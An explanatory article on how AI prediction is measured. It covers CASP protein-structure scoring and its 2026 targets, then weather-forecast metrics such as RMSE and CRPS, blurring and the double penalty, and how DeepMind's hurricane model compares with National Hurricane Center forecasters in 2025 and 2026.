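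Some errors were clearly in the predictions. One target was a fragment of a bird virus protein. In the experimental structure, the end of the fragment folds back and joins a flat sheet, probably because the rest of the protein is missing. Most models showed this end as a long helix sticking out, as AlphaFold3 predicts for the longer natural sequence. But four of the five models from one group, Wallner, resembled the experimental structure, so a better prediction was possible with the information available.

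A plateau in scores is weak evidence that the measurement has reached its limit, because scores also stop rising when methods stop improving, and most CASP entrants in 2024 relied on AlphaFold. Scores for protein complexes, for example, jumped in 2022 but rose only a little in 2024, and the assessors thought easier targets might explain some of the later gain. Yet few people would say that predictions of complexes are as accurate as experiments.

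One score for complexes, the interface contact score, combines the share of predicted contacts between chains that match measured ones with the share of measured contacts that the model predicts. If the experiment finds 50 contacts and a model predicts 50, of which 40 are correct, the model scores 0.8. The best models of each complex averaged about that in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have no data on how high a score experimental error allows, but think the limit is probably above 0.8.

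The average doesn't show how many targets were predicted badly. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the targets were highly challenging, and that each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Abriata and Dal Peraro add that predictions for half of all targets were only partially good. Antibodies were especially difficult. When two proteins have evolved together, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, and AlphaFold can use these pairs to work out where the proteins touch. But the body makes antibodies against new targets within weeks, so there is no shared evolutionary history to learn from.

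### What CASP tests now

For the 2026 round, CASP cited the "performance plateau" of 2024 and said its main goal was to bring about breakthroughs where deep learning had yet to deliver. Its new list of structures to predict consists largely of the previous round's weak points:

| What entrants predict in 2026 | How the 2024 round went |
|---|---|
| Immune complexes, such as antibodies bound to their targets | The leading group did poorly on three of eight |
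| Small molecules bound to proteins | AlphaFold3's median error was just over 1 Å, but it had many large misses |
| RNA, DNA and their complexes with proteins | Nearly all models of RNA were poor unless a related structure was available |
| Ensembles, the several shapes that one molecule can take | Of ten targets, five were partial successes, and only one of these had an accurate model of a new shape |
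| Difficult proteins: large ones, membrane proteins and those with few known relatives | Most of the low scores for single proteins came from large ones |

Most small molecules in the 2024 test came from drug companies, which had measured how the molecules bind to well-known drug targets. Modellers usually count a prediction as a success if its error is within 2.5 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing which compound to make next would want an error below 1 Å, and about half of AlphaFold3's predictions were less accurate than that. Entrants also predicted how strongly each molecule binds. Their rankings agreed only loosely with the measured ones, with a rank correlation of at most 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not improve their rankings, so inaccurate structures can't have been the main problem.

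With RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods. Models were usually accurate on the standard base pairs that hold the double helices together, but much less accurate on the unusual pairs that help shape the rest of the molecule. In one example, the model closest to the experimental structure had none of its six unusual pairs. A likely reason is the lack of training data, since laboratories released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

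The target counts reflect the shift. By early June 2026, CASP had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, counting each protein once even if entrants later got a second try at it with more information.

The results reported from the conference so far are mostly rankings. Mao and Yang, citing the EnsembleFold team's supercomputing centre, report that the team was also the most accurate at predicting stoichiometry. It also came first at estimating the accuracy of models, on all three sets in that test. Its first place for immune complexes does not show how many it got right, or whether any group improved on the five out of eight that the leading group got right in 2024.

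### Do harder targets extend the old scale?

CASP can still score difficult single proteins by GDT_TS. But the averages of different rounds are no longer comparable, because an average of 85 on a set of large viral proteins could be a better result than 90 on the proteins of 2020. Running an old program on the new targets solves this problem. In 2024, CASP did this with ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold2. ColabFold and AlphaFold3 had the same median score, but ColabFold scored more than ten points lower on seven hard targets.

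However, hard targets bring the measurement limit closer if their ground truth is less certain. The share of experimental structures from cryo-EM rose from seven of 52 in 2020 to 49 of 101 in 2024, partly because CASP had added RNA and larger complexes. Sharper cryo-EM maps would help, but a large, flexible molecule may not have one exact structure.

The other categories use different scales. Neither an interface contact score of 0.8 nor a rank correlation of 0.42 can be converted into GDT_TS, so AlphaFold2's lead over the expert groups in 2020 can't be extended to drug molecules or RNA. Each new scale needs its own human reference and its own estimate of the score above which differences may only reflect experimental error.

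The ground truth for ensembles is itself uncertain, because a predicted shape that matches none of the measured ones may be wrong or may be a real shape that no laboratory has captured yet. CASP therefore scores some ensembles directly against rawer data. A test in 2024 used two protein domains joined by a flexible linker of six amino acids. Entrants submitted up to 1,000 shapes each, and assessors calculated the X-ray scattering and NMR data those shapes would produce. X-ray scattering reflects a molecule's overall shape, and the form of NMR used reflects how its parts are oriented. None of the 35 submissions came close to matching both sets of data. The submissions that best fitted the scattering data did not rank highly on the NMR data, so the winner would have been different if assessors had chosen a different experiment.

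Another test in 2024 measured the limit directly. The task was to predict where water and ions gather around a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up chemical reactions. Two independent cryo-EM studies had mapped them, and the agreement between the two maps gave an estimate of the highest score a prediction could reach. All 18 submissions fell well short of it. Simulation errors may not be the only reason, because the exact mix of salts and damage from the microscope's electron beam also affect the comparison. But the assessors knew roughly how much the scores could still improve, whereas the organisers in 2020 had to infer this from where a trend line met the axis.

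## How are global weather forecasts scored, and what did AI models beat?

There is a new state of the atmosphere to predict every hour, whereas a protein usually has one experimental structure. A global forecast is a set of maps, one for each combination of a variable (such as temperature), a height and a lead time (how far ahead the prediction is). Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 produces 84 maps for every six-hour step over 15 days. When developers report that a model won on 99% of "targets", each target is one of these combinations, not a day or a place.

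### Three scores

The usual score for a single forecast is the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − truth)²)

The average covers every grid box and every forecast in the test, and boxes near the poles count less because they are smaller. Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 degree.

The anomaly correlation compares departures from normal, where "normal" is the long-run average for that place, date and time of day. If F is the forecast minus normal and T is the truth minus normal, then

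anomaly correlation = sum of (F × T) ÷ √(sum of F² × sum of T²)

with the sums taken over a whole map. A perfect forecast gets 1 and a forecast of normal weather everywhere gets 0. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *WeatherBench 2*, a public benchmark that uses both scores, quote the rule of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that the positions of weather systems stop being useful below 0.6. Doubling every forecast departure leaves the score unchanged, so it measures whether the pattern is right but not whether its strength is.

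Weather centres also run *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions and show the range of weather that could follow. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades the whole set, and lower is better:

CRPS = (average distance from member to truth) − ½ × (average distance between members)

If three ensemble members forecast 18, 20 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 21, they miss by 3, 1 and 1 degrees, or 1.67 on average. The average distance between members is taken over all nine ordered pairs. Three of these pair a member with itself and are 0 degrees apart, four are 2 degrees apart and two are 4 degrees apart, which averages 1.78. The CRPS is the average miss minus half the average distance, or 1.67 − 0.89 = 0.78 degrees.

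A single forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the size of its error. Spread improves the score only when the forecaster really is uncertain. A single forecast of 20 degrees would have scored 1.0 that day, worse than the ensemble, but on a day of exactly 20 degrees it would have scored 0 and the ensemble 0.44.

The CRPS is closely related to the Brier score. Two of the three members are below 20.5 degrees, so the ensemble gives a two-thirds probability that the temperature will stay below that threshold. It doesn't, so the Brier score is the squared difference between 2/3 and 0, which is 0.44. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) defines the CRPS as the integral of this squared difference over all possible thresholds, which again comes to 0.78.

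### The opponent is a computer model

Global weather scoreboards compare AI models with ECMWF's Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a computer model that calculates the motion of the air from the laws of physics. IFS runs both as a single forecast and as an ensemble of about 50, and meteorologists have long considered it the best global model by standard scores. A 15-day IFS forecast takes about 50 minutes on 64 large computers, while GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, makes a 10-day forecast in about a minute on one chip. No human forecasters are scored, and nobody corrects the IFS forecasts by hand before the comparison, so beating IFS doesn't show how AI compares with human forecasters.

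The IFS lost its lead within a few years. *WeatherBench*, the 2020 forerunner of WeatherBench 2, compared physics-based models with the AI models of the time. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) scored those forecasts again with several measures, and the physics-based models were clearly better on all of them. By 2023, an AI model called Pangu-Weather had lower errors than the single IFS forecast, and GraphCast soon beat that forecast on many measures too. Both models learned from decades of past weather. GenCast, also from Google DeepMind, came slightly later and was the first AI model to clearly beat the IFS ensemble, according to Alet and colleagues.

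ECMWF now runs AI models alongside the IFS. It introduced a single forecast, AIFS Single, in February 2025 and an ensemble, AIFS ENS, that July. Google released WeatherNext 2 in November 2025 and WeatherNext 3 in 2026.

| Comparison | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| AIFS against the IFS, 2025 | Errors typically 5–15% lower in the medium range |
| WeatherNext 2 against GenCast, on the weather of 2023 | CRPS 6.5% lower on average, and lower on 99.9% of targets |
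| WeatherNext 3 against WeatherNext 2, on the weather of 2024 | CRPS about 5% lower for upper-level variables |
| WeatherNext 3 against AIFS ENS v2, July and August 2026 | CRPS about 10% lower for upper-level variables in the first week |

The AIFS margin comes from *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's yearly summary of its results, by Haiden and Chevallier. ECMWF develops both models, so it has less reason than an outside company to overstate the AI's performance. Its Technical Advisory Committee also noted that AI forecasts were ahead on many variables and changed less from one run to the next.

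The WeatherNext 3 figures come from its developers, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*. The comparison with AIFS covers only six weeks, and the developers warn against reading much into small differences. The 5% gain over WeatherNext 2 makes a forecast about as accurate as one the older model made six hours closer to the event. Forecasts have traditionally gained about a day of lead time per decade, so six hours in a little over a year is roughly twice the usual pace.

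### A ground truth partly made by physics

Most of these comparisons use ECMWF's analysis as ground truth. ECMWF makes it by correcting a short IFS forecast with observations from satellites, weather balloons and ground stations. Where observations are sparse or hard to use, the analysis depends more on the physics model and can share its biases. Most AI models learn from analyses, so they can learn these biases too and score better for reproducing them.

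Two analyses of the same moment also differ, which makes it hard to choose a fair one to score against. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues score AI models against ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, but they score the IFS against ECMWF's operational analysis. If they used ERA5 for both, the IFS would have an error at hour zero, because its forecasts start from the operational analysis.

Starting from ERA5 also gave the early AI models an advantage. In the benchmark's tests, a forecast that began from ERA5 could benefit from observations made up to nine hours after its official start, compared with three hours for the IFS. GraphCast's errors were up to 5% lower at start times with the longer window. But Pangu-Weather and GraphCast scored about as well when they started from operational analyses as they did from ERA5, so the later observations can't explain most of their lead.

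An IFS upgrade in May 2026 showed how much an AI model can depend on one particular analysis. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old AIFS's errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20% when it started from the new analyses, even though these were supposed to be better. ECMWF had to train the model further on the new data.

Scores can depend even on how an analysis is converted to a grid. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues first scored the surface forecasts of AIFS ENS against the analysis they used for WeatherNext 3. The CRPS of AIFS ENS fell substantially when they instead used the analysis it starts from, although both analyses came from the same raw data. WeatherNext 3 still scored better on most variables and lead times.

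### Checking against instruments

Testers can avoid some of these problems by scoring forecasts against observations, which sometimes favours the AI. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, found that AIFS ENS could score worse than the IFS ensemble at short lead times against analyses, but not against measurements from ground stations and balloons. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), which describes the research version of the same model, compared a coarse grid with a finer one. For wind and temperature about 1.5 km up, the finer version scored worse against analyses but much better against observations.

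AI models do less well on wind near the ground. Lang and Magnusson found the IFS ensemble more accurate than AIFS ENS at stations, and *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found the same at every lead time it examined. It also reports that post-processing, a statistical correction based on past forecasts and observations, "drastically changes the picture", so a raw score can depend heavily on errors that a user could correct. Yet *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) found that the single AIFS forecast had improved on station wind as well as temperature, as measured by RMSE, perhaps partly because RMSE rewards smoother forecasts.

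The choice of ground truth affects rain scores most. At short lead times, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was up to 60% lower than that of earlier global ensembles when scored against satellite estimates, up to 30% lower against US radar and up to 10% lower against rain gauges. The gauge test used 24-hour totals and the others used six-hour totals, so the three figures aren't strictly comparable. WeatherNext 3 makes two rain forecasts, one of them trained on the satellite product used as ground truth. That forecast scored better than the other against the satellite product but worse against radar, so it may have learned to reproduce the satellite product's errors.

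Rasp, Babenko and colleagues trained part of WeatherNext 3 on data from weather stations and tested its temperature forecasts at stations they had held back. WeatherNext 3's CRPS was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% lower than the IFS ensemble's. But the IFS forecasts had only a simple correction for altitude. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues cite studies in which post-processing improved the CRPS of physics-based ensembles by up to 20%, so WeatherNext 3's lead over a post-processed IFS ensemble would probably be smaller.

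Scoring forecasts against weather stations also has problems. Large parts of the world have few stations, and a thermometer in a valley may not represent the grid box around it. Wind measurements are so noisy that even very short forecasts score badly, and forecasting further ahead adds comparatively little error. Here too, the measurement limit makes real differences between models harder to see.

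### How a blurred forecast gets a better score

Imagine a row of five grid boxes and a storm that drops 9 mm of rain on the middle one.

| | Rain in each box (mm) | Sum of squared errors | RMSE (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 | | |
| Sharp forecast, one box off | 0, 0, 0, 9, 0 | 162 | 5.7 |
| No storm at all | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 81 | 4.0 |
| Blurred forecast | 0, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 54 | 3.3 |

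The sharp forecast loses 81 points for missing the storm where it occurred and another 81 for predicting it where it didn't, which meteorologists call the *double penalty*. A forecast with no storm would have scored better. The blurred forecast scores best, even though it predicts drizzle over three boxes and would not trigger a warning set at 5 mm.

The penalty for misplacing a weather feature is largest when the feature is small, because a slight shift is enough to separate the forecast storm from the real one. The formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a 50 km displacement over a thousand times the penalty for a thunderstorm system as for a planet-sized wave of the same strength.

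Developers trained early AI models to minimise squared error, so the models learned to produce blurred forecasts. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) analyses a simple case in which a forecast has a correlation ρ with the truth. If the forecast varies as much as the real weather does, its RMSE is √(2 − 2ρ) times the weather's standard deviation. Multiplying every departure from normal by ρ lowers this to √(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.6, the RMSE falls from 0.89 to 0.80 standard deviations. This 11% improvement requires no new information and is as large as many of the margins between AI and physics-based models.

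This uniform shrinking doesn't change the anomaly correlation, but a model can still raise the correlation by smoothing away only the details it can't predict.

Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues found clear signs of blurring. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast forecast a reasonable track for Hurricane Laura in 2020 but made the storm too weak. For rain, the single IFS forecast scored best on a measure that sorts days into dry, light and heavy, but the order of the models reversed on RMSE. After three to six days, the average of the IFS ensemble often had the lowest RMSE of all, even though it is too smooth to be a possible state of the atmosphere.

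A forecast can also become more realistic without scoring better. AIFS v2 forecasts rising and sinking air in the tropics at about the right strength for the first time, but Clare and colleagues report that such improvements did not directly lead to better scores.

### Scoring the whole range

An ensemble can express uncertainty without blurring. In the five-box example, three members might each forecast a sharp 9 mm storm, one in the second box, one in the third and one in the fourth. The CRPS is then 1 in the second and fourth boxes, 4 in the third and 0 elsewhere, for a total of 6, compared with 12 for the blurred forecast, 18 for the misplaced storm and 9 for the forecast without a storm. The ensemble scores best, every member shows a realistic storm, and a user can read off a one-in-three chance of heavy rain in each of the three boxes.

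ECMWF and Google therefore train their newer models on the CRPS. During training, AIFS ENS and WeatherNext 2 produce two forecasts from different random noise, and the score rewards them for being close to the truth but penalises them for being too alike. GenCast instead avoids blurring by starting from random noise and refining it step by step. Smoothing can't explain these models' lead over the IFS ensemble the way it could explain a single forecast's lead on RMSE.

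But the CRPS is calculated separately for each box, so it misses how each member's forecasts combine across boxes. Suppose one member forecasts 9 mm in all three middle boxes and the other two forecast no rain. Each box still has one wet member and two dry ones, so the total CRPS is still 6. But the members now forecast total rainfall of 27, 0 and 0 mm when the true total is 9 mm, which would give a river authority a poor idea of the flood risk. If the CRPS is instead calculated on the total rainfall over all five boxes, the ensemble of single storms gets a perfect 0 and the new one gets 6.

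Real models have a mild form of this problem. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues write that training on the CRPS lets WeatherNext 3 "cheat" on how neighbouring places vary together, and some of its individual forecasts contain faint hexagonal patterns from the model's internal grid. The damage seems limited so far, because the team saw no systematic loss of skill when they scored averages and maximums of rain over larger areas. Alet and colleagues ran similar tests on WeatherNext 2, which beat GenCast by 8.7% on area averages and 7.5% on area maximums.

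### Evidence on extremes

Blurring should harm forecasts of extreme weather most. AI models also learn from only a few decades of data, which may include nothing like a new record, whereas the equations in a physics-based model apply to record heat as to any other weather.

For single forecasts, the answer depends on how testers treat false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the IFS predicts record-breaking events far more often than AI models do. The IFS therefore tends to win when testers look only at cases where an extreme event occurred, as Zhang and colleagues did earlier in 2026. A model that forecast a record every day would look perfect in such a test. AI models tend to win when false alarms count more than misses. Once the researchers separated out calibration errors, such as forecasting extremes too rarely, all the models contained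 similar amounts of information.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also compares the information in single forecasts. It finds a slight advantage for the AI models. GraphCast and FuXi, another AI model, were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking barely changed at record-breaking levels.

The results for ensembles are more favourable to AI. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that AI ensembles outperformed leading physics-based systems for most variables and lead times, even for weather beyond the local historical record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports the same for record-breaking heat. So earlier AI models were weak on record-breaking weather at least partly because they were trained to give one average answer.

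There is less evidence on very heavy rain. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues scored probabilities only for amounts up to 4 mm in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare for a reliable test. When Storm Hans hit the southern Alps in April 2025, instruments recorded up to 446 mm in 24 hours. Lang and Magnusson show that both ECMWF ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the peak rainfall. AIFS ENS underestimated it more, probably in part because its grid boxes are about 30 km wide, compared with 9 km for the IFS.

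## Do AI models beat human weather forecasters?

The global comparisons leave out human forecasters, but weather services have long employed people to improve on computer forecasts, and some have measured the improvement. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) scored the US centre's rain forecasts by threat score, which is hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. For an inch (25 mm) or more of rain on the first day, the forecasters' threat score was 20–40% higher than those of two US models over two decades, and 5–15% higher than that of ECMWF's single forecast between 2008 and 2012. The forecasters also reduced the error of computer forecasts of maximum temperature by about 5%, and by about 15% in the rare cases where they changed the forecast by 4.4 °C or more.

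On two tasks, human forecasters did no better than the best automatic products, which combined many forecasts and corrected their usual errors. For rain, there was no statistically significant difference in accuracy between people and software in 2012. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, ECMWF's corrected ensemble was more accurate than the forecasters. Conventional software had therefore caught up with people on these tasks about ten years before AI models caught up with the IFS.

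Hurricanes allow a more recent comparison, because the National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its forecasters' official forecasts alongside the models.

### How the NHC scores a forecast

The NHC calculates the track error, the distance between a storm's forecast position and its best-track position, in nautical miles (1.85 km each) at eight lead times from 12 to 120 hours. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), the agency's review of the 2025 season, compares this error with that of a simple model called CLIPER5. The model, named after "climatology and persistence", predicts a storm's path from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, without any information about the atmosphere around it.

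If CLIPER5 misses by 200 miles on average and a forecast misses by 60, then

skill = 100% × (200 − 60) ÷ 200 = 70%

The official Atlantic forecast's results in 2025 were close to this example. At 48 hours, its error was 53 miles and CLIPER5's was 191 miles, which gives a skill of 72%.

The baseline helps separate bad forecasts from difficult storms. The NHC uses a similar baseline for a storm's intensity, meaning its strongest sustained wind. For 72-hour intensity forecasts in the Atlantic, the forecasters' skill rose from 43% in 2020–24 to 50% in 2025. The average official error increased from 10.9 to 15.8 knots, but the baseline's error increased proportionally more, from 19.2 to 31.6 knots. The adjustment is rough, especially for tracks several days ahead. From 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained only 23% of the year-to-year variation in the official five-day track error.

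The NHC compares a model with its forecasters only on the occasions when both made a forecast. Its comparison with Google DeepMind's hurricane model therefore leaves out the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 and the first five in the eastern Pacific, for which the model was not available. Counting only the shared forecasts raises the official five-day error in the eastern Pacific from 100 miles for the whole season to 112 miles.

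The official and model forecasts also need to be ready at the same time. An official forecast comes out three hours after its nominal start, before the large models have finished their latest runs. The NHC therefore takes a model's previous run, usually six hours old, and shifts it to match the storm's current position and strength. Forecasters can consult this adjusted version, and the NHC scores the same version. The comparison slightly favours the forecasters because they have newer observations.

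### Tracks in 2025

DeepMind's entry is the average of an ensemble of 50 forecasts. These are the average track errors for 2025, in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 hours | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 hours | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
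| 72 hours | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 hours | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 hours | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15–18% lower than the official forecast's at every lead time from 24 to 72 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, and the lead does look slight on the skill scale, where DeepMind scored 78% at 48 hours and the official forecast scored 74%. At four and five days the two were about level.

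In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model did better than the NHC's forecasters from 48 hours on, with errors 27% lower at four days and 22% lower at five. The official track errors from 24 to 120 hours were themselves the NHC's lowest ever in that basin that year. The storms were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, but the forecasters' skill was also well above its recent average.

The official forecast was still better than the leading physics-based models. In the Atlantic at 72 hours, it missed by 81 miles, compared with 103 for ECMWF's model, 129 for the main US global model and 67 for DeepMind's.

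The samples are small. The five-day averages cover 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these are forecasts of the same storm made six hours apart, which tend to have similar errors. A few storms could have produced the advantage at any one lead time.

The NHC also has a stake in both sides of the comparison, because it judges its own forecasters and worked with Google on the AI model. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) lists Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors on the scientific paper about the model. These ties could bias the NHC towards either its forecasters or the model, but the calculation is simple enough to leave little room for favouritism.

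### Forecasting the wind

Human forecasters did better on intensity. In the Atlantic, their errors were always within 1.5 knots of DeepMind's. The forecasters had lower errors at 12 hours, and DeepMind had lower errors from 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters had lower errors at every lead time, with the widest gap at 60 hours (10.1 knots, compared with 12.8 for DeepMind).

*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) combined the two basins and reported an average error of 10.7 knots for both the forecasters and DeepMind's model. The comparison slightly favored the model because it used DeepMind's latest runs, which forecasters would not have had in time.

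The hardest and most dangerous cases are storms that intensify rapidly, by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts by the critical success index, also called the threat score. In both basins from 2023 to 2025, the official forecast scored higher than the models forecasters had at the time. However, DeepMind's model first ran in 2025, so most of that record predates it and is little help in judging it.

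Allen and colleagues compared the official National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts with DeepMind's on cases of rapid intensification in 2025. The average error was 20.1 knots for the NHC and 23.8 for DeepMind, and almost all of the error in both came from underestimates. A forecaster could do well on these cases by always predicting strong winds, but the NHC's forecasters didn't do this. Over all storms, their forecasts were too high by only 0.6 knots on average, while DeepMind's were too low by 4.5. The NHC's lead of 3.7 knots on rapid intensification is uncertain. For a third system with an average error of 20.9 knots on the same cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 to 29.3.

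The AI may also be more useful when it gives probabilities. According to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025, but did poorly at shorter lead times. Human forecasters have satellite images and sometimes aircraft measurements that arrive after the model's last run, which probably helps them most in the first few hours.

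### An AI model that forecast tracks well and winds badly

ECMWF's single AI forecast also had lower track errors than the official forecast over the two basins in 2025, but it showed no skill on intensity. Judging it by tracks alone would therefore badly overrate it as a hurricane forecaster. Allen and colleagues measured an average intensity error of 35.3 knots, more than three times that of the forecasters. The model's average bias was also 35.3 knots, on the low side, so it underestimated the intensity of practically every storm.

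The cause is blurring, and the model's grid makes it worse because it is too coarse to capture the narrow ring of strongest winds around a hurricane's centre. DeepMind largely avoided the problem by also training its model on the recorded tracks and winds of nearly 5,000 past storms.

Allen and colleagues trained a system to correct ECMWF's forecasts after they were made, using the storms of 2016 to 2024, and tested it on those of 2025. The correction reduced the average error from 35.3 to 11.0 knots, statistically level with both DeepMind and the official forecast. For rapid intensification, the error fell from 71.1 to 20.9 knots. A coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours from a small number of instructions by one scientist.

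This test took place after the season. The correction also used storm data that the agency had revised in hindsight, although switching to the data available at the time raised the errors by at most 0.3 knots. If the result holds in live forecasting, any weather service with a good AI track forecast could forecast intensity about as accurately as the NHC.

### Is the official forecast still better than any single model?

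Wallace Hogsett was the NHC's science and operations officer during the 2025 season. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he asks readers to focus on the official forecast, because verification over many storms shows it to be "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast".

The track figures for 2025 contradict this. DeepMind had a lower track error than the official forecast in 13 of 16 comparisons, which covered eight lead times in each of two basins. The statement mostly holds for intensity, where DeepMind had the lower error in only three of the 16 and tied in one.

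Hogsett may have had a longer period in mind. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the best single model in the Atlantic was ECMWF's physics-based one, and its track skill was about 5% lower than the forecasters'. That comparison excludes DeepMind's model, which had run for only one season. Hogsett's statement fairly described hurricane forecasting until 2024.

### The 2026 season

DeepMind's lead on tracks lasted into a second year. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026) reports scores through 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the NHC. In those scores, DeepMind's track error at five days was as much as 30% below the official forecast's. On intensity, DeepMind and the forecasters were about level, and both were behind HCCA, an automatic blend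 of models that corrects each one for its past errors.

In Franklin's later figures, which Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, DeepMind was still ahead of the official track forecast in mid-October in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. All these scores are preliminary because the NHC had not finished reviewing the season's storms.

They also come mostly from one ocean. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports ten named storms in the Atlantic but only one hurricane, Isaias, compared with seven in an average year. Isaias formed in October, so the 30% figure includes no Atlantic hurricanes. Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

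In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's errors were already 22–27% lower at four and five days in 2025. A 30% lead in a season of mostly Pacific storms could therefore be the same advantage as the year before, and it doesn't show that DeepMind now leads at five days in the Atlantic.

### Forecasters who use the AI

The NHC's forecasters can look at DeepMind's forecast before they issue their own, so the AI may improve the human scores it is compared with. The 2025 season was the first in which they used AI models in live forecasting, although some of the models' forecasts didn't always arrive in time. Google DeepMind writes that its model helped the NHC predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica that October.

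This makes DeepMind's lead look smaller than its lead over forecasters without AI would be. Nobody issues an official forecast without AI for comparison, but the skill score allows a rough estimate, because it adjusts for how difficult each season's storms were. The figures for 2020–24 show what forecasters achieved before they had these models:

| Track skill | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 4 days ahead |
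|---|---|---|
| Official forecast, 2020–24 | 70% | 68% |
| Official forecast, 2025 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepMind, 2025 | 77% | 82% |

In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind leads the forecasters of 2025 by about 7 points, but those of the previous five years by 14. We can't credit the AI with all of the forecasters' improvement, because skill varies from year to year and other tools improved too.

Forecasters who can see the AI's forecast could copy it, but they still do worse than the AI, partly because they blend its forecast with other guidance. Blending is normally a good strategy, but it works best when no single model is much better than the rest. Suppose the AI has a typical error of 50 miles and the other models have one of 70. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of only 43 miles. But if the errors have a correlation of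 0.8, because both forecasts tend to miss in the same direction, the average has a typical error of 57 miles, and the forecaster would have done better to use the AI alone.

Conventional models at first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model forecast the Florida Panhandle from the start. On 7 October, the NHC moved its forecast east but kept it west of the tracks from DeepMind and the HCCA consensus model, as EconoTimes reported in *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). Two days later the storm came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Three days before landfall, DeepMind's model had predicted its timing to within a few hours.

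DeepMind's forecast of Isaias's strength, though, was worse than the NHC's, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Michael Brennan, the agency's director, told her that forecasters blend the best models because every storm poses different challenges.

Human forecasters still add some accuracy to a blend of models. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official hurricane track forecast was more accurate than HCCA, one such blend, at every lead time up to four days, by as much as 7%. Part of that margin may come from the AI forecasts rather than the forecasters' own judgement.

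### The price of a steady forecast

Forecasters also try to keep their predicted track consistent from one forecast to the next, which the track error doesn't measure. A model can move a predicted landfall a long way in one run and move it back in the next. People who have to decide on an evacuation can't respond to every change, so forecasters adjust their track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. Lowry writes that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

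Suppose new model guidance moves a storm's predicted position 80 miles east, but the forecaster moves the official track only 40. If the new guidance is right, her caution adds 40 miles to her error. If the storm stays on its old course, she misses by 40 miles instead of 80. Caution therefore reduces accuracy only when the shifts are usually right, and the loss grows as the models improve. The NHC's figures don't show how much of DeepMind's lead comes from forecasters' caution.

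Cangialosi and colleagues measure consistency by how much a forecast for four or five days ahead changes from one cycle to the next. From 2023 to 2025, the official forecast was more consistent than the models they compared it with, which did not include DeepMind's.

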